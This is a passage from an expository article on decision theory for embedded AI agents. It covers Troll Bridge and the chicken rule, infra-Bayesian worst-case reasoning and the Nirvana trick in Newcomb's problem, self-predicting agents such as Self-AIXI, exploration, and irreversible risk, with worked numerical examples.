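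The zero-probability rule has other problems. Benson-Tilsen warns that in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical statements, the rule may only raise an action's probability to an infinitesimal, which is smaller than any ordinary positive number. A small positive probability makes an action's expected value well defined, but that value may still not be sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always takes the left path unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. Suppose the left path is worth 5 and the right path 10, but a damaged agent that goes right loses 100. If the agent goes right, it must be damaged, so it calculates an expected value of −100 for the right path and goes left. The rule never applies, because the probability of going right is tiny but not zero. Applying the rule to every improbable action amounts to forced exploration, which a troll can also punish.

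### Demski's proposed way out

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski distinguishes two values for an action. The conditional value is what the agent expects after adding "I take this action" to what it knows. The counterfactual value is what it uses to choose. He argues that the two should agree, because otherwise someone could offer the agent a series of bets that it would accept and that together guarantee a loss. But he thinks the agent shouldn't calculate the counterfactual value from the conditional one. The two values can then agree in every real situation and still differ in an imagined one.

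On the Troll Bridge, the values would look like this:

| Situation | Conditional value of crossing | Counterfactual value of crossing | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 10 | 10 | crosses |
| Imagined: a proof exists that crossing pays −10 | −10 | 10 | crosses |

In the imagined situation, the agent crosses because its values favour crossing, which is not a bad reason, so the troll leaves the bridge alone and the agent gains 10. A proof of the statement would therefore no longer make it true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply and there is no Löbian proof. The two values agree in reality, so nobody can exploit a difference between them.

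The troll could instead punish any agent whose two values differ. Demski replies that the troll would then punish every agent that doesn't choose by conditional values, and agents that do choose by them don't cross. No agent could cross safely, so the agent's failure to do so would no longer be evidence of bad reasoning.

Demski presented the proposal cautiously and had not constructed a decision theory that works this way. The proposal needs a rule that makes the two values converge as the agent learns, without letting a proof about an action's payoff determine its counterfactual value. Such a rule is hard to design because it can't simply ignore these proofs. If an engineer proves that an ordinary bridge will collapse, the agent should stay off it. Demski expects the two values to converge where the agent gets good feedback, and probably not elsewhere. The agent may be unable to learn from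 experience that a bridge is unsafe, because it may not survive the crossing.

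## Infinite reward for actions a hypothesis rules out

Benson-Tilsen's agent assigns the highest possible payoff to any action it can prove it won't take. In infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making, a hypothesis can specify what the agent will do and assign infinite reward if the agent does anything else. The theory evaluates every policy by its worst case, although this infinite reward looks like extreme optimism.

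### Sets of distributions and an adversary

In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy (2020) argue that no hypothesis simple enough for an agent to use can describe the world exactly, because the world contains the agent itself and perhaps other, more complex agents. The agent can still learn some of the world's regularities. Suppose it sees a sequence of bits in which every other bit is 0. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis would also have to assign probabilities to the remaining bits, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave them open by including every probability distribution in which every other bit is 0.

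Ignorance to which an agent assigns no probabilities is called Knightian uncertainty. To choose under it, the agent follows the maximin rule:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{e \in \mathcal{E}}\; \mathbb{E}\left[U \mid \pi, e\right]$$

Here 𝓔 is the set of environments that the hypothesis allows and U is the agent's utility. Diffractor and Kosoy picture the minimum as the choice of an adversary, Murphy, who sees the agent's policy and then picks the worst environment for that policy. An agent can also assign probabilities to several such sets. It then averages over the sets but still assumes the worst within each.

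An observation can put the maximin rule in conflict with the agent's earlier plans. In Diffractor and Kosoy's example, the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and says "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment, it gets 1 for naming the side it sees and 0 otherwise. In the other, it gets 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails, but if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Before the toss, the best plan under maximin is to always say "tails", which has a worst-case expected reward of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for naming the side that shows. But once the coin lands heads, either answer might pay 0, so an agent that considers only future reward has no reason to keep to its plan.

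The remedy is to remember what each environment would have paid if the coin had landed the other way. The agent evaluates a return f in each environment as

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f] + b$$

where μ is the probability distribution over what can still happen, λ is the weight left on it after the observation, and b is the expected reward from the branches that did not happen. After heads, λ is 0.5 in both environments, and b is 0.5 in the first and 0.25 in the second. Saying "heads" is then worth 1 or 0.25, and saying "tails" is worth 0.5 or 0.75. "Tails" has the better worst case, as it did before the toss.

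### The Nirvana trick in Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, the second box holds $1,000,000 or nothing, depending on a prediction of the agent's choice. An agent that treats this box as simply full or empty and follows the maximin rule will wrongly take both boxes. Taking both (two-boxing) pays at least $1,000, while taking only the second (one-boxing) pays nothing if that box is empty.

The difficulty is that each environment responds to what the agent does, while the predictor responds to the agent's policy. The Nirvana trick gets around this in three steps:

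1. For every policy the agent could follow, add an environment in which the predictor has predicted that policy.
2. If the agent ever acts against the prediction, send it to Nirvana, an imaginary state worth infinite reward.
3. Apply the maximin rule. Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so he avoids every environment in which the agent would reach Nirvana.

Only the environment with the correct prediction is left, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. The table compares this result with those from assigning other values to a wrong prediction. "Actual payoff" means the money the agent would find in the boxes.

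| Value of a wrong prediction | Rule | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual payoff | Worst case | 0 | 1,000 | Two-boxing |
| +∞ | Worst case | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | One-boxing |
| −∞ | Worst case | −∞ | −∞ | Tie |
| Actual payoff | Best case | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | Two-boxing |
| −∞ | Best case | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | One-boxing |
| +∞ | Best case | +∞ | +∞ | Tie |

If the reward is minus infinity and the agent reasons from the worst case, Murphy can always pick an environment that mispredicts the agent, so every choice looks equally bad. Kosoy has confirmed that minus infinity with best-case reasoning gives the same behaviour as the original trick. The infinite value must therefore be positive for worst-case reasoning and negative for best-case reasoning, so that the minimum or maximum never selects a wrong prediction. Its sign does not indicate whether the ruled-out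 action is good.

One critic asked why anyone should add impossible cases with an infinite value and then ignore them, when a designer could exclude them by hand. Excluding them gives the same choice in Newcomb's problem, where an agent that conditions on its own action and gives no credence to wrong predictions also one-boxes.

The methods lead to different actions in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent a much larger sum, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. After seeing tails, an agent that considers only what can still happen refuses to pay, while an infra-Bayesian agent pays because it still counts the reward from the heads branch.

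The infinite reward is also less ad hoc than it first seemed. In a later note on their introduction, one of its authors writes that the trick now "pops straight out" of a more elegant version of the mathematics. Kosoy explains that a hypothesis can instead leave the probability missing once the agent does what the hypothesis rules out. AIXI's hypotheses have missing probability too, which counts as a reward of 0 under the death reading. If outcomes are measured by losses that are never negative, missing probability adds no loss, so it counts as the best possible outcome and has the same effect as Nirvana.

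### Why a finite bonus can be too small

In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, any bonus above $1,000 for a wrong prediction is enough to make the agent one-box. The bonus must be larger when the agent would rarely get the chance to prove the prediction wrong.

Suppose both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the large one if it expects the agent to take only that box when it sees it full, but 1% of the time it does the opposite by mistake. The best policy is to take only the large box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty, which earns $990,010 on average. In an environment where the predictor expects the agent always to take both, the large box is empty 99% of the time, and the agent takes both boxes as predicted and gets $1,000. It can contradict the prediction only in the other 1% of cases, when the large box is full by mistake.

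With a bonus of $10 million, this false environment is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $10 million, or $100,990. That is less than the true environment's $990,010, so Murphy picks it. If someone offered the agent $200,000 to walk away, the agent would accept, although playing is worth almost five times as much. Murphy switches to the true environment only when the bonus exceeds about $99 million. If mistakes happened one time in a million, the bonus would have to be about $1 trillion for Murphy to switch.

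Diffractor and Kosoy consider a finite version in which Nirvana gives the maximum reward at every later step. This simplifies the mathematics and fits better with learning theory, but it handles fewer problems. If total utility ranges from 0 to 1, a contradiction that occurs 1% of the time can add at most 0.01. Discounting weakens the bonus further when the contradiction comes late. With γ = 0.99, a bonus that starts after 500 steps is worth less than 1% of one that starts immediately.

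Even an infinite bonus fails if the predictor never errs. The agent then never sees a full box in the false environment, so it never contradicts the prediction there. The best policy has a worst case of $1,000, the same as always taking both boxes, so the agent has no reason to prefer it. A condition called pseudocausality rules out such problems. It requires, roughly, that an environment not depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has no chance of arising. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which Diffractor and Kosoy now recommend in place of their own introduction, includes a theorem on optimal behaviour under this condition.

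One way to keep the remaining problems is to give the impossible situation an infinitesimal probability and stipulate that even an infinitesimal chance of Nirvana has infinite value. Kosoy leans towards leaving these problems out. She argues that a learner that observes something impossible under a hypothesis has to discard that hypothesis, so we shouldn't expect it to keep following the hypothesis's best policy. This qualifies her claim on the podcast AXRP (2021) that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes" of this kind.

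### When every hypothesis rules out the same action

Suppose an agent has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and its set of hypotheses contains one in which it takes the five and one in which it takes the ten. Taking the ten contradicts the first hypothesis, so Murphy has to use the second, and the ten is worth 10. The five is worth 5 for the same reason. The agent therefore takes the ten without needing a proof about itself.

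If the set contains only the hypothesis in which the agent takes the five, nothing limits the value of the ten, so its worst-case value is infinite. The agent therefore takes the ten, receives $10 instead of Nirvana, and refutes every hypothesis in the set. The chicken rule has the same effect when an agent proves that it won't take some action. The result is good here, but the ruled-out action would have infinite value whatever it did. If the other bill were worth $1, the agent would take it and end up with $4 less than if it had taken the five.

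Random choices create the same problem. Suppose the agent tosses a coin in Newcomb's problem to decide whether to take one box or both. Whichever action an environment predicts, the agent has a 50% chance of contradicting it, so the coin toss has infinite value in every environment. Diffractor and Kosoy therefore restrict the trick to deterministic policies. To randomize, an agent has to use a random number generator in the environment, and other agents may be able to read or bias that generator.

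The formal theory excludes such sets by requiring that, for every policy, each hypothesis must include at least one environment Murphy can choose in which the agent never reaches Nirvana. Otherwise the agent would ignore everything else to pursue a reward it never receives. A designer can meet this condition by including an environment for every policy, as in Newcomb's problem. The condition matters even when the agent holds many other hypotheses, because a set that violates it contributes an infinite value to the average even at a weight of one in a million.

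If such a set did get through, learning would limit the damage. The agent takes the ruled-out action, observes something impossible under that set, drops the set, and acts on the remaining hypotheses. It makes this mistake only once per faulty set, provided it survives the trial and has other hypotheses left. If it has none, the update fails because no probability is left to rescale.

### Kosoy's argument for the worst case

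The mirror image of the trick also solves Newcomb's problem, so the trick gives no reason to prefer worst-case reasoning. Kosoy prefers it because it comes with a guarantee. If the agent can learn which of its hypotheses hold without falling into a trap, then as it becomes more patient, its expected utility approaches at least the level that any true hypothesis guarantees. A hypothesis can be true in this sense even if it describes only part of the world. Kosoy says that best-case reasoning offers no comparable guarantee.

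Guarantees for optimists such as R-max depend on the agent being able to discover its errors, and a hypothesis that leaves part of the world unspecified can prevent this. Suppose that, under the hypothesis, lever A gives a reward of at least 0.46 on every pull, while lever C can give anything from 0 to 1, with a new and unpredictable value each time. An agent that assumes the best pulls C and expects 1. If it gets 0.1, that is consistent with the hypothesis, so it still expects 1 from the next pull. If C keeps giving 0.1, the agent will go on pulling it forever and get at least 0.36 less per pull than it would from A. An agent that assumes the worst pulls A and gets at least 0.46 each time.

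However, the guarantee is only a lower bound, which can be very low. If the set allows every conceivable environment, all policies may have the same terrible worst case, and the rule then provides no basis for choosing between them. One critic also raises the doubt that arose with AIXI, that outcomes outside an agent's control needn't be the worst possible.

Diffractor's answer is to give the agent several hypotheses that differ in how much they leave unspecified. Suppose half the bits in a sequence come from another agent who seems slightly to favour 1. The agent should never bet on those bits under a hypothesis that makes no prediction about them, but it should under a more informative one. An agent that holds both hypotheses can bet occasionally and stop if it keeps losing, so it profits if the pattern is real and loses little if it isn't. This works for small, repeatable bets, but it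 again makes the agent's caution depend on which hypotheses its designer included.

Another critic objected that the sets may describe an agent's tastes instead of the world. A designer can translate a wide range of attitudes to risk into a set of possibilities with a worst-case rule, so the agent's behaviour alone doesn't show whether it is ignorant or merely dislikes gambling. Kosoy replies that in the simplest case a set does express a claim about the world, which is that the true distribution is in the set. In the more general case, the guaranteed utility varies with the true distribution, so the claim is a matter of degree.

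Kosoy also thinks the main question is what an agent can learn, which puzzles leave out if the agent already knows the rules. In 2021 Bell and colleagues showed that standard learners based on action values can fail to reach an optimal policy when the environment responds to the policy itself. Kosoy says an infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches the best reward in repeated problems of this kind if they are pseudocausal. When she made this argument, nobody had proposed an algorithm with good learning rates for the general case.

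### A first implementation

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It handles problems with one state and finitely many outcomes. The agent stores a finite list of evaluators of the form λE[f] + b, scores each candidate policy by the lowest value any evaluator gives it, and picks the highest-scoring policy. With only one evaluator, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent, which they confirmed on four two-lever problems.

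In this version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque one holds up to $10. The agent needs no infinite reward because its beliefs can depend directly on the policy it is evaluating. It knows all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it has nothing to learn. It one-boxed when the accuracy was above 55% and two-boxed when it was below, which is optimal. This is a useful check on the program, though any agent that compared whole policies using the same information would do equally well.

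In another experiment, lever 1 rewards the agent with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and lever 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process can change both probabilities before every pull. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls lever 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It can fall short of the better lever by at most 0.3 per pull, whereas an agent that always pulls lever 1 can fall short by up to 0.5. The classical agents in this comparison were certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose lever 2.

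In the most informative experiment, one lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better lever is a trap that sometimes gives a reward of −1,000. In a safe world, it never does. The reported losses fit runs of 100 pulls with a 1% chance of the −1,000 reward on each pull. The infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities for which lever is better but assigns no probabilities to whether the world is risky or safe. The table shows the median regret, measured against the best policy for the true world, and the share of runs with a catastrophe. The Bayesian agents in the table always take the action with the highest expected reward.

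| Risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Pessimism protected the agent from a badly wrong prior but gave no advantage over a correct one. Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian agent acts on a hypothesis drawn at random according to its current beliefs, hardly helped when the prior was wrong, with a median regret of still 595.2.

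The prior had to be very wrong to cause this failure. With a 1% chance of losing 1,000, a Bayesian agent that knows which lever is better will avoid that lever if it thinks there is more than a 4% chance that the world is risky. A designer who was unsure about the risk and chose even odds would have got the same caution without any Knightian uncertainty.

In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did almost as badly as possible, since the largest possible regret in a safe world is 40. It worked out which lever was better and then avoided it, because that lever would be the trap in a risky world. This also kept it from learning that the world was safe. Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret is still linear, meaning it grows in proportion to the number of pulls. In a safe world, the agent loses 0.4 on nearly every pull for as long as it runs.

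## Agents that predict their own actions

The chicken rule and the Nirvana trick both give a very high value to an action that a model rules out. Another approach is for the agent to predict its own actions with probabilities, as it would any other event, and to value an action at what it would expect on learning that it had taken it. This is evidential evaluation, and choosing the action with the highest such value is evidential decision theory:

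$$Q(a) \;=\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid a] \;=\; \sum_u u\,\frac{P(u,a)}{P(a)}$$

U is the total reward, and P is the agent's joint distribution over its own actions and their results.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* illustrates the appeal of this rule with the twin prisoner's dilemma. An agent and an exact copy of it each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that knows it faces a copy expects 2 on learning that it cooperated and 1 on learning that it defected, so it cooperates. An agent that treats the copy's choice as fixed defects, because defecting gets it 1 more whatever the copy does.

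### At and near probability zero

Once the agent is certain that it will cooperate, the value of defecting is undefined (0/0). *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* instead takes a sequence of distributions that approach the agent's beliefs but give every action nonzero probability, and uses the limit of the action's value along that sequence.

The answer depends on the series. Suppose each distribution gives mutual cooperation a probability of 1 − ε, and ε shrinks to zero. Defecting is worth 1 if the remaining ε is on both players defecting, and 3 if it is on the agent defecting alone. Both series approach certainty that both players cooperate, but only the first gives the agent a reason to cooperate. The paper proves that in general environments, any deterministic policy can be optimal under some beliefs of this kind that experience never contradicts. For example, an agent may believe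 that any departure from its routine would be catastrophic.

A broad enough prior avoids probabilities of exactly zero. Including one hypothesis in which everything happens at random is enough, because it gives every finite history a positive probability. But the value of a rare action then depends on the hypotheses that gave that action the highest probability, which may be strange.

Demski and Garrabrant's cosmic-ray case shows the effect. With the same payoffs as before (5 for going left, and for going right 10 if healthy or −100 if damaged), let q be the probability that the agent goes right while healthy, and c the probability that it goes right because of damage. Then

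$$Q(\text{right}) \;=\; \frac{10q - 100c}{q + c}$$

This is higher than 5 only if q is more than 21 times c. Both probabilities can be tiny, since only their ratio matters.

Experience can make the ratio worse. Suppose the right path used to be worth nothing, so the agent has gone left on all n trips so far. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate probabilities from past outcomes, puts q, the chance of a healthy right turn next time, at 1/(n + 2). If c is one in a million, q falls below 21c after about 47,600 trips. If the right path then becomes worth 10, the agent keeps going left and never learns that it could have gone right safely.

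People also make odd predictions about themselves. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who is sure to take a $10 bill over a $5 bill and thinks "I'd have to be blind" to take the $5 bill. This prediction is harmless because the $5 bill is the worse choice. The formal agent is mistaken about the better option, and the mistake keeps it from getting the evidence that would correct it.

### Sink or swim

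*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that replaces most of its planning with predictions of its own actions. Self-AIXI keeps one weighted average of hypotheses about its environment and another, its self-model, of hypotheses about its own policy. It estimates the value of each possible next action, assuming that it will afterwards behave as its self-model predicts, and takes the action with the highest value. It then updates the self-model on that action.

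At first this amounts to planning one step ahead. Once the self-model has learned to predict those choices, optimizing one more step before them amounts to planning two steps ahead, and so on. The embedded Bayesian agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* can plan in the same way, but each of their hypotheses covers both the agent and its surroundings. Their own actions can therefore be evidence about the rest of the world, including copies of themselves.

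*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives an example, which Wyeth credits to Diffractor, of how one-step planning can fail. An agent on an island would like to be on another one, but would much rather stay where it is than drown. It is an excellent swimmer and could easily cross if it jumped into the water, though it could also choose to sink.

Suppose each step on the first island pays 0.9, each step on the second pays 1, and drowning pays 0 forever. The agent jumps in one step, which still pays 0.9, and in the next it chooses whether to swim. If it swims, it gets 1 from then on. With γ = 0.9, and with values scaled so that a constant reward of 1 is worth 1, staying is worth 0.9. If the agent thinks it would swim with probability p, then

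$$Q(\text{jump}) \;=\; 0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9p \;=\; 0.09 + 0.9p$$

The agent jumps only if p is above 0.9. With p = 0.8, it values jumping at 0.81 and stays ashore. But if it were in the water, it would swim, because it values swimming at 1 and sinking at 0, so jumping is really worth 0.99. The agent correctly predicts every action it takes, because its only error is about a choice it never reaches.

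How much the agent must trust itself depends on how good the safe option is and how many later choices could go wrong. If staying gave a reward of 0.5, the agent would try to cross whenever it thought its odds of success were better than even. If crossing took ten strokes and the agent could sink at each one, it would need to trust itself about 99% on every stroke, even ignoring the extra delay.

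### What the convergence proofs assume

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's, but the proof needs an assumption that rules out cases like this one. Let D be the gap between the best achievable value and the value of behaving as the self-model predicts. The assumption, which they call being sensible off-policy, is that from some time on

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[D \text{ after } a]\Big] \;\le\; (1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[D \text{ after the agent's own action}\big], \qquad 1+\alpha < \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

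No alternative action may lead to a much larger gap, on average, than the action the agent takes. The excess must be below about 11% when γ = 0.9 and below about 1% when γ = 0.99.

The proof then compares the gap at one step with the gap at the next. If β is the most that one well-chosen action can add to the value the self-model predicts, the gap now is at most β + γ(1 + α) times the gap one step later. Repeating the argument limits the gap to

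$$\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\alpha)}$$

As the self-model learns to predict the agent's choices, β tends to zero and takes the gap with it.

In sink or swim, the gap is 0.99 − 0.9 = 0.09 after staying and 1 − p after jumping. When p = 0.8, the gap after jumping is 0.2, more than twice the gap after staying. Whenever p is 0.9 or less, the gap after jumping is at least 0.1/0.09 = 1/γ times the gap after staying, so the assumption fails in exactly the cases where the agent stays ashore. This supports Wyeth's complaint that the assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion.

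Catt and colleagues conjecture that the condition holds except for some exotic sets of hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses a similar condition for its one-step planners and reports that it fails for mixtures based on Solomonoff's prior, the kind of universal prior that AIXI uses. The proofs also require the agent's own policy to be among the policies it considers possible. Catt and colleagues left open how to arrange that, but later work does it with reflective oracles, idealized devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle.

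Catt and colleagues also ran practical approximations of both agents on five small games for 10,000 steps each. The self-predicting version did better in three games and about equally well in the other two. But the other version simulated its future with random moves, so the comparison mainly shows that a learned policy guides simulation better than random moves do. Both versions also took about 200 random actions per run, with a probability that started at 20% and decayed. The experiments therefore don't show whether a self-predicting agent would escape its false beliefs without being forced to explore.

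### Why Wyeth's theorem broke

Wyeth tried to replace the off-policy condition with one that was easier to interpret. His theorem concerned an agent that acts in a deterministic environment and gives a weight of at least 1 − δ to the true hypothesis about both the environment and its own policy. He argued that the agent would be nearly optimal for a small enough δ, since an agent that optimizes each step and expects to keep doing so should need no further condition.

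He has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof expands the agent's value into a sequence of best choices, which works only if the agent's value estimates for actions it doesn't take are nearly right or too high. These estimates can be far too low, because an agent can be right about its own policy and still be wrong about situations that the policy avoids.

Two hypotheses are enough to show the problem on the island. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.999 to the truth, which is that it stays ashore but would swim if it were in the water, and 0.001 to a hypothesis in which it jumps and then sinks nine times in ten. The first hypothesis gives jumping a probability of zero, so learning that it had jumped would move all the weight to the second. Jumping is then worth 0.18, so the agent stays ashore and the first hypothesis remains true. The result is the same if the first hypothesis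 starts with a weight of 0.999999.

As in the cosmic-ray case, the agent mistakenly treats a good action as evidence that something is wrong with itself. If it ignored that evidence and kept the weights at 0.999 and 0.001, it would value jumping at about 0.99 and jump. Wyeth finds the Self-AIXI paper inconsistent about whether the self-model should update on an action under consideration, though he thinks it is meant to. He doubts that his theorem is true as stated, but suggests that a special choice of reflective oracle might repair it.

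### Three remedies

A programmer can force the agent to take every action occasionally. Suppose that on 1% of steps the islander picks one of its two options at random. It will first jump after about 200 steps on average, and when it does, it will almost certainly swim and learn that jumping leads to swimming. Wyeth shows more generally that if every action always has some fixed chance of being taken, and the agent's hypotheses include the truth, its action values converge to the correct ones.

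But the random actions continue in the water. If the crossing took 100 strokes and the agent had a 0.5% chance of randomly sinking at each one, it would get across only 61% of the time. The agent would then be right to stay ashore, because forced exploration would have made the imagined danger real.

Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it can learn that going right is safe during exploration while still believing that going right at any other time means damage. They suggest that the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do, which extends the chicken rule from certainty to near-certainty.

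An agent can draw the wrong conclusion from exploration even when the exploration is unpredictable. In one example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A rare random theft may go unpunished because nobody could foresee it, so the agent's experience suggests that stealing is worthwhile. But the interviewer would not hire an agent whose policy was to steal.

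The second remedy is to explore only when the expected benefit of the information exceeds the expected loss from getting it. Suppose the agent in the cosmic-ray case thinks that if it went right, there would be a 1% chance that it was healthy. Testing this has a 99% chance of losing 105 compared with going left, and a 1% chance of gaining 5 on this trip and every later one. Without discounting, the test is worthwhile only if at least 2,080 trips remain and the agent will use what it learns. A one-step planner uses its self-model to predict whether it will, so if it expects to keep going left regardless of the result, the information has no value to it.

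On the island, the information comes too late, because the agent either crosses or drowns. It could practise in shallow water instead. By Laplace's rule, nine swims without sinking would raise p to 10/11, just enough for the agent to jump, if its self-model treats shallow and deep water alike. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that agents with broad priors already explore somewhat for information, but often too little to overcome a firm belief in catastrophe. It suggests Thompson sampling as a more active method, though researchers would still have to adapt it to agents that predict themselves.

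An agent can also plan all its future choices and assume that it will carry them out. It then values jumping at 0.99 and jumps. Wyeth objects to this approach with an example he credits to Samuel Alexander, in which a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's hardware and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into these rooms, each time planning to behave properly. Suppose a successful cleaning visit is worth 1, but 30% of visits end in an accident and are worth −9 instead. The planner values every visit at 1, although the average is −2. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn from its accidents and stay out.

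*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also considers agents that plan their next k choices and use the self-model to predict the rest. In the ten-stroke crossing, an agent that is 95% confident it will make each stroke would have to plan nine of the eleven choices, including the jump. As k grows without limit, the agents approach optimal play by the standard of their own beliefs, without needing the off-policy condition. But longer plans reduce the influence of the self-model, which keeps the robot out of the radioactive room.

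### Should a deliberating agent predict its choice?

Some philosophers deny that an agent should assign probabilities to the options it is choosing between. Isaac Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction, and Wolfgang Spohn argued for a similar restriction. Wyeth applies the slogan to AIXI, which plans its decisions rather than predicting them.

One argument against assigning probabilities to one's own actions starts from the idea that the bets people will accept reveal their probabilities. Suppose someone choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill can buy a ticket that pays $6 if they take the five. The five and the ticket together bring in $11, so buying the ticket and taking the five is worthwhile at any price below $1. That suggests a probability of 1/6 for taking the five. If the ticket pays $10, the highest acceptable price is $5, which suggests a probability of 1/2.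 These numbers reflect only the payoffs, because the bet changes the choice it is supposed to measure. Levi and Spohn also saw no use for such probabilities, since a person decides by comparing what the options would bring about.

Critics including James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz reply that this shows only that bets are a poor way to measure such beliefs. A bet can change a belief that already existed, just as a thermometer can warm the water it measures. Someone who has chosen the larger bill a thousand times has good evidence about what they will do next, and it would be odd if they had to ignore it once they began to deliberate.

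The restriction has a drawback for evidential evaluation. The formula for Q(a) needs only the probability of each result given the action, so an agent could take those conditional probabilities as basic, without asking how likely it is to take the action. That avoids 0/0, but the agent then has to get the conditional probabilities from somewhere else. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, they come from the agent's beliefs about how its choice correlates with its copy's. Spohn's later work on games, which inspired the solution concepts in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, uses joint probabilities for all the players' actions, including one's own.

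The restriction also would not get the islander into the water, because Levi's argument concerns the options an agent is choosing between now, and the islander's doubt is about a choice it would make later.

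## Irreversible harm and the choice to ask for help

The islander can't easily correct its fear of drowning, because testing the fear is fatal if it is justified. Lever C has been a milder case so far, since the agent lost only one round's reward on a bad pull. Suppose the agent pulls one lever a day and has 1,000 days left. Lever A gives a reward of 0.6 a day. Lever C gives 0.9 a day if it is good and nothing if it is bad, and a single pull shows which it is.

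Let p be the probability that C is good. If a bad C costs only that day's reward, the agent can go back to A for the other 999 days and earn 599.4. Trying C is then worthwhile if

$$900p + 599.4(1-p) > 600$$

A good C gains 300 and a bad one loses 0.6, so p has to be above 0.6/300.6, or about 0.2%. If a bad C breaks the machine for good, the agent earns nothing more, and the condition becomes

$$900p > 600$$

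Now p has to be above 67%. The table repeats the calculation for other horizons.

| Days left | Needed if a bad C costs one day | Needed if a bad C breaks the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 17% | 67% |
| 100 | 2% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 67% |

A longer future makes a recoverable test more attractive, but not an irreversible one, because the possible loss from an irreversible test grows as fast as the possible gain. Even if a bad C breaks the machine only one time in a hundred, the agent with 1,000 days left needs p to be above 2.2% to justify the test, nearly 11 times the threshold for a harmless one.

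The value of advice changes even more. Suppose p is 50% and a technician knows whether C is good. An agent that asks can expect a return of 750. If a bad C is harmless, an agent that tries it without asking can expect 749.7, so the answer is worth 0.3. If a bad C permanently breaks the machine, the agent can expect at most 600 without asking, so the answer is worth 150, which equals the return from 250 days of pulling lever A.

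### Agents that have to try everything

The usual guarantees for optimists assume a finite diameter, which means the agent can recover from any mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They study agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning that in every environment whose probabilities a program can compute, the agent's value approaches the best it could still achieve. An agent stuck in a trap still meets this standard, just as it still meets the optimist's error bound.

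Cohen, Catt and Hutter make one assumption about the true environment, which they call No Heaven. They assume that the agent's value never approaches the maximum, as it would if near-maximal rewards were going to continue forever. They then prove that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if the agent keeps meeting some recognizable situation in which a fixed routine would cause the event with at least some minimum probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or eventually "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer has such opportunities to destroy itself.

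The proof shows that the agent has to try everything:

1. Suppose the agent carries out some routine only n times, although the situation in which it could do so keeps recurring.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the true one until the routine has been completed once more, and then gives the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent's observations are the same in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second, it keeps passing up the maximum reward, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there.
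4. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore repeat every such routine without end. If one of them has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is 0.7%, and it tends to zero.

The theorem gives no timescale, and the destruction might take longer than any real machine would last. Incapacity also includes the case of an agent whose maintainers have removed every hazard. The result is mainly an argument against requiring optimality in every computable environment, since these include environments where the next jump off a cliff leads to paradise. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He never tested it, so he could never be certain that he wasn't missing something wonderful.

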